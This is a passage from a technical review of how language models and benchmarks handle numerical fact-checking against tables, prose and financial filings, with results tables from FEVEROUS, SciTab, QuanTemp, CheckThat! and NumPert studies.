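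The researchers' own system scored 18 percent. It found all the necessary evidence for 29 percent of the claims, and it got only about 62 percent of the verdicts on those claims right. In a separate test, the researchers supplied the correct cells and sentences, known as gold evidence. The system's F1 scores were then 0.89 on supported claims and 0.87 on refuted claims, but only 0.34 on claims that Wikipedia does not contain enough information to judge.

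People also found the search difficult. Two annotators checking the same claim agreed on the verdict with a kappa of 0.65, but this rose to 0.92 on claims for which they had chosen identical evidence. Some of the remaining disagreements arose because annotators miscounted when they had to count many cells.

FEVEROUS provides less evidence about arithmetic. Annotators marked numerical reasoning as the main difficulty for about 10 percent of claims, and the researchers' system had no component for it. Later work still treats the search for evidence as a separate problem. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) reports a system that beat the best existing models on two datasets that supply the table but only matched them on two that require a search.

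### SciTab

*SCITAB* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) builds a dataset from sentences that describe results tables in computer science papers, so the original claims were not written for a test. InstructGPT, a language model, wrote versions with the opposite meaning and new claims that the table could not settle, and computer science students checked all of them. Of the dataset's 1,225 claims, 37 percent are supported, 34 percent refuted and 29 percent impossible to decide from the table.

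One claim compares a system's productivity with random chance. To check it, a model has to use the caption to match "Prod." to productivity, find the value of 57.5 percent, take random chance to be 50 percent, and subtract to get 7.5 percentage points.

Lu and colleagues broke 100 claims down in this way and found an average of 4.76 steps per claim, with a maximum of 11. Only about 15 percent of the steps were addition, subtraction or division. Looking up a cell accounted for 21 percent, comparing two numbers for 20 percent, and background knowledge for 23 percent.

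They also examined why 60 of the refuted claims were false. In 42 percent, the result of a calculation was wrong. In 33 percent, an approximate word such as "halved" was wrong, so the verdict depended on how much tolerance the word allows. In 10 percent, the claim was partly right.

In 2023, every model except GPT-4 scored barely above guessing on SciTab, and asking models to write out their steps or write programs did not help much. SciTab's tables all come from one field, so the results may not carry over to others. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) therefore introduced claims about tables from materials science, medicine and finance.

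### Which kinds of number cause errors

In *Exploring the Numerical Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Akhtar, Shankarampeta and colleagues (2023) rewrote the numbers in claims about tables to find out which numbers models have trouble with, since a low score does not show this. They tested ten models, seven of which they had trained on such claims. The next table shows changes that should not affect the verdict and their average effect on the seven trained models. The percentages are relative to each model's original accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 60 counts as 25 percent.

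| Change | Example | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits to words, or the reverse | 1986 → nineteen eighty-six | −5% |
| Format | 3rd June, 1986 → 03-06-1986 | −5% |
| Unit | 1.85 metres → 185 centimetres | −5% |
| Rounding | $116,111,561 → about $116,000,000 | −12% |
| Comparison | after 2000 → after 1995 | −27% |
| Negative number | −3 → minus 3 | −34% |
| Range | 37 → between 31 and 43 | −35% |

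The models handled new ways of writing the same value fairly well. They did much worse when they had to judge whether a number was above or below another, or within a range, which requires knowing its size. These results are averages, and individual models differed widely, especially on negative numbers. One model's accuracy fell by 94 percent when the word "minus" replaced the minus sign, while another's hardly changed. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that some models had learned to associate the minus sign with a particular verdict.

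The models also accepted many false claims. When the researchers introduced a wrong unit or a faulty conversion, accuracy fell by an average of 42 percent. When they gave a wrong result for a calculation, it fell by an average of 57 percent in six of the seven models.

GPT-3.5, given two examples in its prompt and no training on these claims, was much steadier. No change in the table shifted its accuracy by as much as 10 percent, although it too missed many false results. These models are now several generations old. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) also criticizes the study for using synthetic inputs and short contexts, unlike the long documents that fact-checkers read.

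### Letting code do the calculation

The main remedy for wrong arithmetic is the one that worked for DROP: the model writes a query or a short program, and ordinary code runs it. For the unemployment claim, a model could write:

```
start = table["Unemployment rate"][2010]
end = table["Unemployment rate"][2019]
fall = (start - end) / start
print(0.45 <= fall <= 0.55)
```

The program prints True. It reads the exact values from the table and divides them correctly, which handles the fourth step. If the model writes "Unemployed" instead of "Unemployment rate", the program still runs without an error but prints False. Running the program also cannot establish whether 2019 means the calendar year or the financial year, or whether 45 to 55 percent is a fair reading of "halved".

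Separating calculation from interpretation has worked well on TabFact. *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (2025) reports that a system called Dater was the first to beat the human score. Dater used a large language model to break each statement into simpler parts, and handled numerical computation separately from the logic.

*Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) compared four methods using the same models. The table gives the accuracy of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on TabFact's complex statements and on 429 SciTab claims. SQL is a language for querying databases.

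| Method | TabFact, 8B | TabFact, 32B | SciTab, 8B | SciTab, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.0% | 64.1% | 58.7% | 52.9% |
| Written steps | 77.6% | 84.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| SQL queries | 83.8% | 86.4% | 61.3% | 61.5% |
| Python programs | 82.0% | 85.9% | 57.1% | 58.0% |

On TabFact, using code instead of written steps raised the smaller model's score by 4 to 6 points but the larger model's by less than 2, presumably because the larger model made fewer arithmetic mistakes for code to prevent. On SciTab, both models did better with written steps. That fits the claims in SciTab, because some of the steps in checking them require background knowledge or interpreting a vague phrase, which a program cannot do. However, the differences were only a few points on 429 claims and could be due to chance.

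Part of the problem on SciTab was how the models used the tools. In an automatic method called SIMBA, a model compares its successful and failed attempts and adds rules to its own instructions. This raised the 32B model's score with Python from 58.0 to 69.2 percent, slightly above the 68.8 percent it reached with written steps and improved instructions.

### Company accounts in 2026

Financial reports make the matching step harder because the same item can appear for several years and in different units. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a system that checks each part of this step before it calculates anything. The system relies on XBRL, the machine-readable labels that companies attach to figures in their official filings. Each label records what the figure measures, its period and its unit.

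In one example, VeriFin checks a language model's answer for Apple's total operating expenses in the 2025 financial year. It finds the labelled figures for research and development, $34,550 million, and for selling, general and administrative costs, $27,601 million. It takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, never from the answer it is checking. The sum is $62,151 million, and VeriFin accepts the answer if it is within $0.5 million of that total, which is half a unit in the last digit reported. If it cannot establish a figure or a formula, it gives no verdict.

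Hall and colleagues compared VeriFin with a language model acting as judge. These are the results for answers written by GPT-5.5.

| Dataset | Questions | Wrong answers accepted by the judge | Wrong answers accepted by VeriFin | Right answers rejected by VeriFin | No verdict from VeriFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 1 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 31 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

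VeriFin accepted no wrong answers from any of the six models tested, but on TAT-DQA 91.3 percent of its verdicts were correct, compared with 92.1 percent of the judge's, and it gave no verdict on a fifth of the questions. Its advantage is that it errs by rejecting correct answers, which takes a person some time to review, whereas a wrong figure that gets through may end up in a report. The tests also suited VeriFin, because the researchers built XBRLFiling from the same declared relationships that VeriFin uses to find formulas, and 19 of the 59 definitions in VeriFin's list were specific to FinanceBench.

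VeriFin rejected some correct answers because of errors that exact calculation cannot fix. It checked one answer for 2025 against figures for 2026. In another case, it confused the net value of a company's property and equipment with the gross value, and so adjusted for depreciation unnecessarily.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) found a different failure when models checked whole sets of accounts for consistency. The test used simplified accounts from 43 large US companies and 62 versions in which one number had been changed. Nine of fourteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reported errors in at least 95 percent of the unaltered accounts. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, made no false alarms and caught all 62 errors. However, stray decimals had made some of the changed numbers easier to spot, and after Panda rounded them, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 79 percent of the errors.

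The false alarms were rarely due to bad arithmetic. GPT-4.1 made 41 of them, and in 39 the discrepancy it reported was real but harmless. For example, it added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and flagged a mismatch with the $35.0 billion listed for total current assets. The simplified accounts had left out the other current assets. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it listed simple sums to check without warning that some lines might be missing. The results cover only this prompt, and a better one might prevent many of the false alarms.

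Ordinary code had the same difficulty with missing lines. A program that checked 15 relationships known to hold in the unaltered accounts raised no false alarms but found only 52 percent of the errors. When Panda extended it to 30 relationships, including some that involved missing lines, it caught every error and also flagged every unaltered set of accounts.

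## Checking numerical claims against written evidence

Systems still do poorly at checking real numerical claims against prose. In a 2025 competition, the best system scored 59.5 out of 100 in English, hardly more than the best system of 2024. It is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from bad arithmetic, because most tests don't separate arithmetic errors from failures to find evidence, missing context and debatable verdicts.

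### When the evidence is one sentence

*EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) supplies one sentence as evidence, so the model doesn't have to search for it. The model must judge whether a second sentence follows from the first, a form of natural language inference. In one item, a farmer has 6,048 lambs, each black or white, and 193 are white. The claim that 5,855 are black follows, because 6,048 − 193 = 5,855. In another, a candidate has 48 percent of the vote with 99.6 percent of precincts counted. It follows that he will fall short of 50 percent, because too few precincts remain to make up the difference.

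EQUATE has five test sets. Three come from real text, and software generated the other two from maths problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPT here is OpenAI's first GPT model.

| Test set | Pairs | Commonest label | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 968 | 50.7 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| Older inference tests | 166 | 57.8 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| Economics headlines on Reddit | 250 | 58.4 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
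| Comparisons, such as "less than 700" | 7,500 | 33.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| Arithmetic problems | 722 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 71.5 |

Across all five sets, the nine published models in the study scored on average 0.7 points below a program that always gives the most common label. GPT did best, scoring 5.8 points above that program. GPT and BERT beat the program by about 22 points on news but did no better than it on arithmetic. Much of the lead on news came from matching words, since GPT's accuracy fell from 72 to 51 percent when the researchers changed a number to make true claims false.

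Q-REAS, the researchers' own system, extracts each quantity with its unit. Ordinary code then searches for an equation that produces the claim's number from the numbers in the evidence. This worked much better on the generated sets, but Q-REAS often misread ordinary language. For example, it compared "two people" injured in an attack with "two people" who carried it out, because the units match. It also could not infer that suspects aged 16 and 17 are "two teens", which requires knowing what a teenager is and counting.

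### Claims from fact-checkers

*QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 English claims that 45 fact-checking organisations had already judged. It includes only claims with more than one quantity or date, and a check of 1,000 claims found this filter 95 percent accurate. A classifier sorted the claims into four kinds and was right for 199 of the 250 that people checked, so the shares below are approximate. The last column gives the macro-F1 of the best system that had to find its own evidence.

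| Kind | Share | Example | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 47% | Ohio's unemployment rate is 7.2%, but over 10% with people who have stopped looking | 57.0 |
| Temporal | 27% | A 1974 comedy film inspired the title of an Aerosmith song | 60.3 |
| Interval | 15% | Homeowners in Austin pay about $1,300 to $1,400 towards schools elsewhere | 56.5 |
| Comparison | 11% | One body recorded 20 times more vaccine reactions than the government regulator | 52.5 |

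Each claim is labeled True (19 percent), False (58 percent) or Conflicting (23 percent), for claims that are partly right. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. A system that always answers "False" gets an F1 of 72.6 on that label and 0 on the others, which gives a macro-F1 of 24.2.

The evidence consists of 423,320 snippets from web searches. V, Anand and colleagues excluded more than 150 fact-checking sites so that a system couldn't copy the published verdict. In their system, GPT-3.5 splits the claim into yes-or-no questions, the system retrieves a snippet for each question, and a version of RoBERTa reads the snippets and chooses a label. For comparison, the researchers also supplied gold evidence, which here means the fact-checker's written justification.

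| System | Evidence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt | Retrieved | 36.5 |
| GPT-3.5, examples in the prompt | Retrieved | 47.0 |
| RoBERTa, search with the claim only | Retrieved | 52.5 |
| RoBERTa, search with questions | Retrieved | 57.1 |
| RoBERTa with earlier numerical training | Retrieved | 58.3 |
| GPT-3.5, examples in the prompt | Gold | 53.4 |
| RoBERTa | Gold | 62.9 |

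Small models trained on the claims did better than the much larger GPT models, which had only a few examples in the prompt. But training also lets a model learn which sorts of claim tend to be false. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) reports that RoBERTa still scored 50.7 when trained on the QuanTemp claims without any evidence. A large part of the scores in the table could therefore come from the wording of the claims or from facts the model already knew.

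### The 2025 competition

CheckThat! is an annual set of fact-checking competitions at CLEF, a European conference on information retrieval. Its 2025 task on numerical claims used QuanTemp's training data, a test set with new English claims, and smaller collections in Spanish and Arabic. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports 258 valid entries from 13 teams.

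Le, Badache and colleagues (2025), from the LIS laboratory in Marseille, came first in all three languages. They used one open language model to write questions, another to retrieve evidence, and a third, a 24-billion-parameter model trained on the task, to give the verdict.

| Language | Labels | Winning macro-F1 | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 59.5 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 3 | 50.3 | 36.0 |
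| Arabic | 2 | 96.2 | 63.5 |

In English, this was the only entry to beat the strongest QuanTemp baseline, and the difference was not statistically significant. The organisers attribute part of the high Arabic score to the fact that the Arabic data had no Conflicting claims. The other three Arabic teams had the same two labels and scored between 36 and 64, so this cannot be the whole reason. The organisers also credit the winners' retrieval method and their decision to train the language model instead of only prompting it.

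In *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with training more directly. They tested the same model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, with prompting and with training, and also trained a small RoBERTa model. The evidence was either the full text of the top search result or the three sentences that best matched the claim's words.

| System | Evidence | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
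|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompted | Three sentences | 45.3 | 41 |
| Llama, prompted | Full document | 60.9 | 40 |
| RoBERTa, trained | Three sentences | 59.0 | 35 |
| Llama, trained | Three sentences | 64.2 | 43 |
| Llama, trained | Full document | 94.5 | 42 |

Training seemed to help a great deal on the validation claims, which the team had set aside from the available data, but it raised the score on the official test by only one to three points. The reported score of 94.5 is also doubtful, because the F1 scores given for the three labels average 88.4.

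Anik and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have overfitted, learning patterns that held only in the validation data, or that the test evidence differed in structure and style. Overfitting cannot explain why the prompted model fell by about 21 points on full documents, because that model was not trained on the task. It fell by only about 4 points when given three sentences. Something about the full documents probably made the validation claims easier, and the comparison between prompting and training is more trustworthy on the test set, where the two methods scored nearly the same.

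### Choosing among several attempts

A language model can give different verdicts on the same claim if it tries more than once. Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025), in *Think Right, Not More*, used this variation to improve accuracy. Their method is a form of test-time scaling, which means spending more computation on each question after training has finished. It has four steps:

1. A search finds three snippets of evidence.
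2. A language model writes ten lines of reasoning about the claim, each ending in a verdict. A setting called temperature adds randomness, so the attempts differ.
3. A smaller model, the verifier, gives each attempt a score.
4. The system outputs the verdict of the attempt with the highest score.

To train the verifier, the researchers generated attempts for QuanTemp's training claims and marked each one z = 1 if its verdict matched the fact-checker's and z = 0 if it did not. If v is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, training minimises

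loss = −[z log v + (1 − z) log(1 − v)]

An attempt that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if its verdict is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, so the verifier learns to give high scores only to attempts that are likely to be right.

The method should help most against what Chungkham and colleagues call reasoning drift, in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning because it misreads or overanalyses varied evidence. In one example, the claim is that money sent home by Kenyans abroad reached a record of over 400 billion Kenyan shillings in 2021. One snippet confirms this figure, and another gives the total as 3,718 million US dollars. The two amounts match at an exchange rate of about 108 shillings to the dollar, but the model treated them as different and answered "Conflicting". The verifier picked an attempt that answered "True".

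Reasoning drift affected about 34 percent of a sample of 100 claims. GPT-4o-mini judged each claim first, and two volunteers corrected its mistakes. The model was right only 69 percent of the time. Because the sample is small, the 34 percent figure could be off by about nine points either way by chance. The definition of reasoning drift is also broad enough to include both missed currency conversions and mistakes that have nothing to do with numbers.

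Easy claims don't need ten attempts, so an adaptive version makes only one when a claim looks simple. The researchers defined a training claim as simple if the model judged it correctly without splitting it into questions. To classify a new claim, they compared the language model's internal vectors for it with typical vectors for simple and complex claims.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
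|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote of ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Verifier chooses from ten | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Adaptive version | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice from ten | 72.9 | 66.0 |

Chungkham and colleagues report an 18.8 percent gain in macro-F1 on QuanTemp over single-attempt checking. This relative gain matches Llama's rise of 8.4 points, from 44.8 to 53.2, when the verifier chooses from ten attempts on every claim. The adaptive version's relative gain works out at 20 percent for Llama and 8 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive version was also 1.8 times as efficient as making ten attempts for every claim, but still slower than making one.

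Majority voting hardly helped because a model often repeats the same mistake. For a claim about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine of ten attempts wrongly answered "Conflicting", but the verifier chose the tenth. Splitting claims into questions, which had improved the search in QuanTemp, lowered the score slightly here, from 53.2 to 51.8. The researchers found that some questions concerned side issues and caused more drift.

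All the methods in the table used the same evidence, so the improvement cannot come from better retrieval. It may not come entirely from better reasoning, though. The verifier reads the claim, the attempt and its verdict, and it was trained on thousands of claims with known labels. It could have learned to predict "False" from a claim's wording, as RoBERTa did without any evidence. The verifier also raised scores on ClaimDecomp, a separate set of political claims, but this is only weak evidence against that explanation because both datasets draw on the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

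The best result here, 53.9, is below the 58.3 that a trained RoBERTa model reached in 2024 on the same test set. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini are small models, and more capable ones might start from a higher score or make different errors.

### Ranking the reasoning in 2026

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the next competition, which was based on this method. The organisers supplied 20 reasoning traces (GPT-4o-mini's written attempts to reach a verdict) for each training claim, whose correct verdict was known. Teams trained a verifier to rank the traces for new claims, then gave a verdict based on the highest-ranked ones. The data included 8,000 English, 3,260 Arabic and 2,808 Spanish claims.

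A team's final rank depends equally on macro-F1 and on Recall@5, the share of useful traces that appear in the team's top five. If eight traces are useful and four of them are in the top five, recall is 4/8, or 0.5. A trace counts as useful if it leads to the correct verdict, so a lucky guess counts as much as a sound argument, which is the same problem as with spurious derivations.

A sample entry from the CheckThat! Lab (2026) shows how this can happen. The claim describes a photograph from an alleged hack, and the correct label is Conflicting. Nine of the 15 traces end in "False" and six in "Conflicting", but for much the same reason: the evidence does not mention the photograph. Ranking the six above the nine would improve the team's score without identifying any better reasoning. The claim also states how many people are in the picture, but this number could not be checked because the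 search had found nothing relevant.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes how one team trained a language model to rank the traces and tested whether splitting claims into smaller ones improved the ranking. The organisers kept the leaderboard private until submissions closed. Their published descriptions give the rules but not the final results, so we cannot tell from them whether ranking traces led to better verdicts than in 2025.

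### Telling arithmetic from other failures

V, Prabhu and Anand provide the best estimate of how much a failed search matters. They collected new evidence for the QuanTemp claims, using only pages published before each claim. The original collection had included later pages, which a fact-checker would not have had. GPT-3.5 wrote the search queries from the fact-checker's finished article, which shows what the fact-checker had needed to look up. A real system would not have that article, so the result indicates what a very good search would achieve.

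| What RoBERTa receives | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The claim only | 50.7 |
| Evidence found by searching with the claim | 55.3 |
| Evidence found with the article-based queries | 58.9 |
| The fact-checker's justification | 62.9 |

The article-based queries found 54 percent of the relevant evidence in the top ten results, compared with 32 percent for the claim alone, but the better retrieval raised macro-F1 by only 3.6 points. V, Prabhu and Anand think the gain was small mainly because models understand numbers poorly in context. Their experiment does not test this explanation directly. It also exaggerates the improvement in retrieval, because the evidence they counted as relevant came from the article-based queries.

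The last row is more informative because the model receives a justification. This contains the relevant facts and usually explains what they imply, so the model has little left to find or calculate. RoBERTa still scored only 62.9, so most of its errors must have a cause other than a failed search. A stronger model, though, might make better use of good evidence and so lose more when the search fails.

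Only EQUATE tests arithmetic separately, in one set of problems, and the newest models it tested date from 2018. The studies of fact-checkers' claims score the final verdict, which may be wrong for reasons other than arithmetic. In a preliminary error analysis, Anik and colleagues list numerical reasoning, contradictory evidence and missing facts as common causes, but do not say how common each was. The 2026 traces could be used to count these causes, since they show whether a model calculated wrongly or had no evidence.

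An accurate figure can mislead when context is missing. One QuanTemp claim is that under a Republican tax plan, families earning $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence gives the same amount, but only for 8 million of the nearly 122 million households in the lower three income groups, or 6.5 percent. The fact-checker rated the claim False. A system that matched the $794 but ignored who would pay it would get the verdict wrong without making an arithmetic error. Another claim compares the cost of detaining an immigrant for a year with the cost of a year's schooling, which implies that people usually spend a year in detention. None of the studies counts such errors separately.

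**Disputed labels.** One version of the QuanTemp system judged the tax claim Conflicting, which is defensible because the amount was right for some families. Fact-checking organisations use many different scales, which V, Anand and colleagues had to reduce to three labels. Conflicting is the hardest label to separate from the others. Even with the fact-checker's justification, RoBERTa's F1 was 48.8 on Conflicting, against 82.9 on False. A second fact-checker's verdicts on the same claims would show how much of this difficulty comes from real disagreement. EQUATE gives a rough idea of how often judgements differ. On 100 pairs of news sentences, much simpler than a political claim, the combined judgement of five crowdworkers matched the experts' 85 percent of the time.

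### Are numerical claims harder than other claims?

Both sets of CheckThat! organisers state that numerical claims are harder to verify than others, and cite QuanTemp and FEVEROUS, the Wikipedia benchmark, as evidence. Neither benchmark compares numerical and non-numerical claims under the same conditions. FEVEROUS records how often numerical reasoning was the main difficulty, but not how systems would do on similar claims without numbers.

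QuanTemp compared RoBERTa trained on numerical claims with RoBERTa trained on a mixture of numerical and other claims. With gold evidence, the version trained on numerical claims scored 62.9 and the version trained on the mixture scored 58.7. Specialised training therefore helped on numerical claims, but the experiment did not test either version on other claims. Training on the mixture slightly raised scores on True and False claims. The whole loss was on Conflicting claims, where F1 fell from 48.8 to 33.8.

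Chungkham and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison because they ran the same models on QuanTemp and on 200 claims from ClaimDecomp, a dataset whose creators did not select claims for containing numbers.

| System | QuanTemp | ClaimDecomp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one attempt | 44.8 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 47.3 | 43.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 7B version | 42.3 | 38.3 |
| Trained model with gold evidence | 62.9 | 59.7 |

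All four systems did better on the numerical claims, but this does not prove that numerical claims are easier. ClaimDecomp is small, some of its claims also contain numbers, and it focuses on claims with several parts. Differences in the mix of labels can also change macro-F1 considerably. On QuanTemp, always answering "False" scores 28.4 on temporal claims and 16.5 on comparisons, because a larger share of the temporal claims are false.

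A fair test would take numerical and non-numerical claims from the same fact-checkers, match them by topic, date and verdict, and give both to the same system with the same search. Until someone does this, it remains possible that systems perform poorly on numerical claims mainly because they perform poorly on real-world claims in general.

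## What happens when the number in a claim is changed

Changing only the number in a claim shows whether a system compares that number with the evidence. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best models rejected about nine in ten claims in which researchers had replaced a correct number with a wrong one. They usually accepted claims in which symbols hid the number, and most of their errors were on these claims. Small models trained on altered claims made very few mistakes, although part of what they learned was to recognise the alterations.

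### The test and its six changes

One true claim in Aarnes and Setty's 2026 study is that US unemployment fell to 3.5 percent in February 2020, and the evidence gives the same figure. The researchers changed "3.5%" to "six percent", which made the claim false. A model with no special training accepted both versions. The model had the right evidence and had judged the original claim correctly, so a failed search or a disputed label cannot explain its error on the altered one.

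This study and the earlier *NumPert* both alter claims from QuanTemp, a collection of numerical claims reviewed by fact-checkers. The researchers left out claims labelled Conflicting, removed verdict summaries from the evidence, and then changed the numbers in six ways.

| Change | Original | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word form | 3.5% | three point five percent | thirty-five percent |
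| Approximation | 50 years | about 50 years | about 5 years |
| Range | 30 million | 25–35 million | 10–15 million |
| Random value | 12 points | none | 47 points |
| Negation | 5% | none | −5% |
| Masking | 3.5% | none | #### |

The changed claims that are still true help identify models that reject any claim with an unusual-looking number. Akhtar and colleagues had used most of these changes in their tests on tables, but they did not hide numbers.

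The false numbers in *NumPert* vary in how far they are from the original. A false word form is only 10 percent above it, while a false approximation starts from a value 40 or 50 percent too high or too low. A model that accepts errors of 10 percent will therefore miss the false word forms but still catch most of the false approximations.

### Results in 2025

In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty tested ten language models, some both with and without written reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for five of the models when the prompt contained only instructions. For altered claims, this is the percentage the model rejected.

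| Model | Unaltered true claims | Approximation | Range | Random value | Word form | Negation | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 | 94 | 92 | 89 | 86 | 33 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83 | 95 | 93 | 97 | 84 | 55 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 88 | 82 | 91 | 69 | 63 | 11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84 | 78 | 80 | 85 | 59 | 43 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85 | 68 | 75 | 79 | 57 | 25 | 11 |

GPT-5 did better on most of the altered claims than on the originals because it tended to answer "false". It wrongly rejected 24 percent of the unaltered claims, so it would have scored about 24 percent on altered ones even if the changes had no effect on its answers. It scored far higher than that on approximations, at 94 percent, but only 20 percent on masking, where it judged claims with hidden numbers much as if the numbers were still there.

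Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar bias on the versions that stay true. It accepted 83 percent of the unaltered claims but only 44 percent when a correct range replaced the exact number. Part of its 93 percent score on false ranges must therefore come from a tendency to reject ranges, whether or not they are correct.

Adding one true and one false example to the prompt often lowered scores. Llama's score on false ranges, for instance, fell from 82 to 58 percent. A third prompt gave six false examples, one for each kind of altered claim. With this prompt, Qwen3-32B's score on masking rose from 16 to 68 percent. For Gemini with written reasoning, the score on negation rose from 59 to 88 percent, but its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 72 to 63 percent. Seeing only false examples may simply encourage a model to answer "false" more often.

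The models' written reasoning explains some of the errors. They often mistook a minus sign for a misplaced hyphen and ignored it. For a claim about federal aid per COVID-19 case, they had to compare $330,000 with the $300,000 in the evidence. Gemini noticed the difference but called the claim "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". Whether that is a mistake depends on how large a difference is acceptable, as it does with a word like "halved".

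Wrong answers also tended to follow longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B generated an average of 876 tokens before a wrong verdict and 397 before a right one. For a claim about 34,000 veterans, where the evidence supported at most 23,000, it generated nearly 7,000 tokens and mentioned the figure from the evidence 198 times. Aarnes and Setty call this overthinking. But a difficult claim could cause both the long reasoning and the error, so cutting the reasoning short would not necessarily help.

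Newer models can also notice a wrong number without giving it much weight. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) changed five numbers in each of 60 research papers so that they contradicted the rest of the text, and had three Claude models review the papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, compared with about one in ten reviews of the unaltered papers. Yet the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Five wrong numbers may not justify a much lower score for a whole paper, so the small drop is weaker evidence than a wrong true-or-false verdict.

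### What GPT-5.4 Pro's average hides

In 2026, Aarnes and Setty repeated the test with newer models and reported that GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0 percent on the altered claims. Its results differed greatly across the six changes, so the average doesn't by itself show that the model misses a quarter of wrong numbers.

| Change | Test claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
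| None (true claims) | 264 | 78.1% | 74.7% | 86.4% |
| Range | 190 | 93.4% | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| Approximation | 139 | 92.7% | 92.0% | 85.1% |
| Random value | 216 | 90.1% | 92.1% | 87.0% |
| Word form | 216 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 69.6% |
| Negation | 52 | 39.2% | 53.9% | 27.3% |
| Masking | 216 | 17.0% | 19.6% | 8.9% |

Masking accounts for a fifth of the altered claims and more than 60 percent of GPT-5.4 Pro's errors. Without it, weighting each score by its number of test claims gives:

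(190 × 0.934 + 139 × 0.927 + 216 × 0.901 + 216 × 0.861 + 52 × 0.392) / 813 ≈ 0.87

The 87 percent result is approximate because the researchers excluded outputs without a readable verdict, which were 2.5 to 4 percent of GPT-5.4 Pro's answers. The published 74.0 percent also seems to include the unaltered claims, since the altered ones alone give 72 or 73 percent.

Leaving out negation as well raises the average to 90 percent. The 39 percent score on negation comes from only 52 claims, so chance could shift it by about 13 points in either direction, but it is still clearly far below the scores for wrong values.

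### Is a claim with a hidden number false?

The low scores on masking count as errors only if hiding the number in a claim makes the claim false, as Aarnes and Setty hold. A sensible argument for this view is that a claim that unemployment fell to "####" gives no figure for the evidence to confirm. A model that takes the figure from the evidence and answers "true" has approved a claim that nobody made. For example, given a claim that a state had bought more than "$########" worth of vehicles, Gemini found a figure of $11 million in the evidence and accepted the claim.

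On the other hand, nothing in the evidence contradicts a claim whose number is hidden. Fact-checking systems usually have a third label for claims that the evidence cannot settle, as Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) note in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* That label fits a claim with a hidden number better than "refuted" does, but the test allowed only "true" or "false". After seeing the six false examples, Gemini wrote that the vehicle claim was "inherently un-verifiable" and then marked it false.

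Accepting these claims is a fault in a fact-checking system, because a reader could take the verdict as support for whatever number was hidden. But failing to distinguish 6 from 3.5 is a different fault, and an average that combines the two understates how well the models compare numbers. Adding a third label to the test would separate models that don't detect the missing number from models that detect it but have no suitable label to give.

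### Training on altered claims

Aarnes and Setty also tried to fix the weakness by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary QuanTemp claims. It then correctly judged 95.8 percent of unaltered true claims and 96.8 percent of unaltered false claims, but it scored only 8.7 percent on altered claims. On an ordinary test, which contains only unaltered claims, it would rank well above GPT-5.4 Pro.

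This is probably because the training data contained no copies of true claims with a wrong number swapped in. The model could learn what true claims usually look like without checking their numbers against the evidence. This fits the earlier finding that a RoBERTa model trained on QuanTemp did fairly well without evidence.

The remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the training data also includes altered claims with their new labels. The researchers used equal numbers of altered and unaltered examples. To save memory, they left the original weights fixed and trained small additions to them, a method called QLoRA. For each selected weight matrix W, the model uses

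W′ = W + BA

where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B and A together contain about 262,000 at the size used here, and only these change during training.

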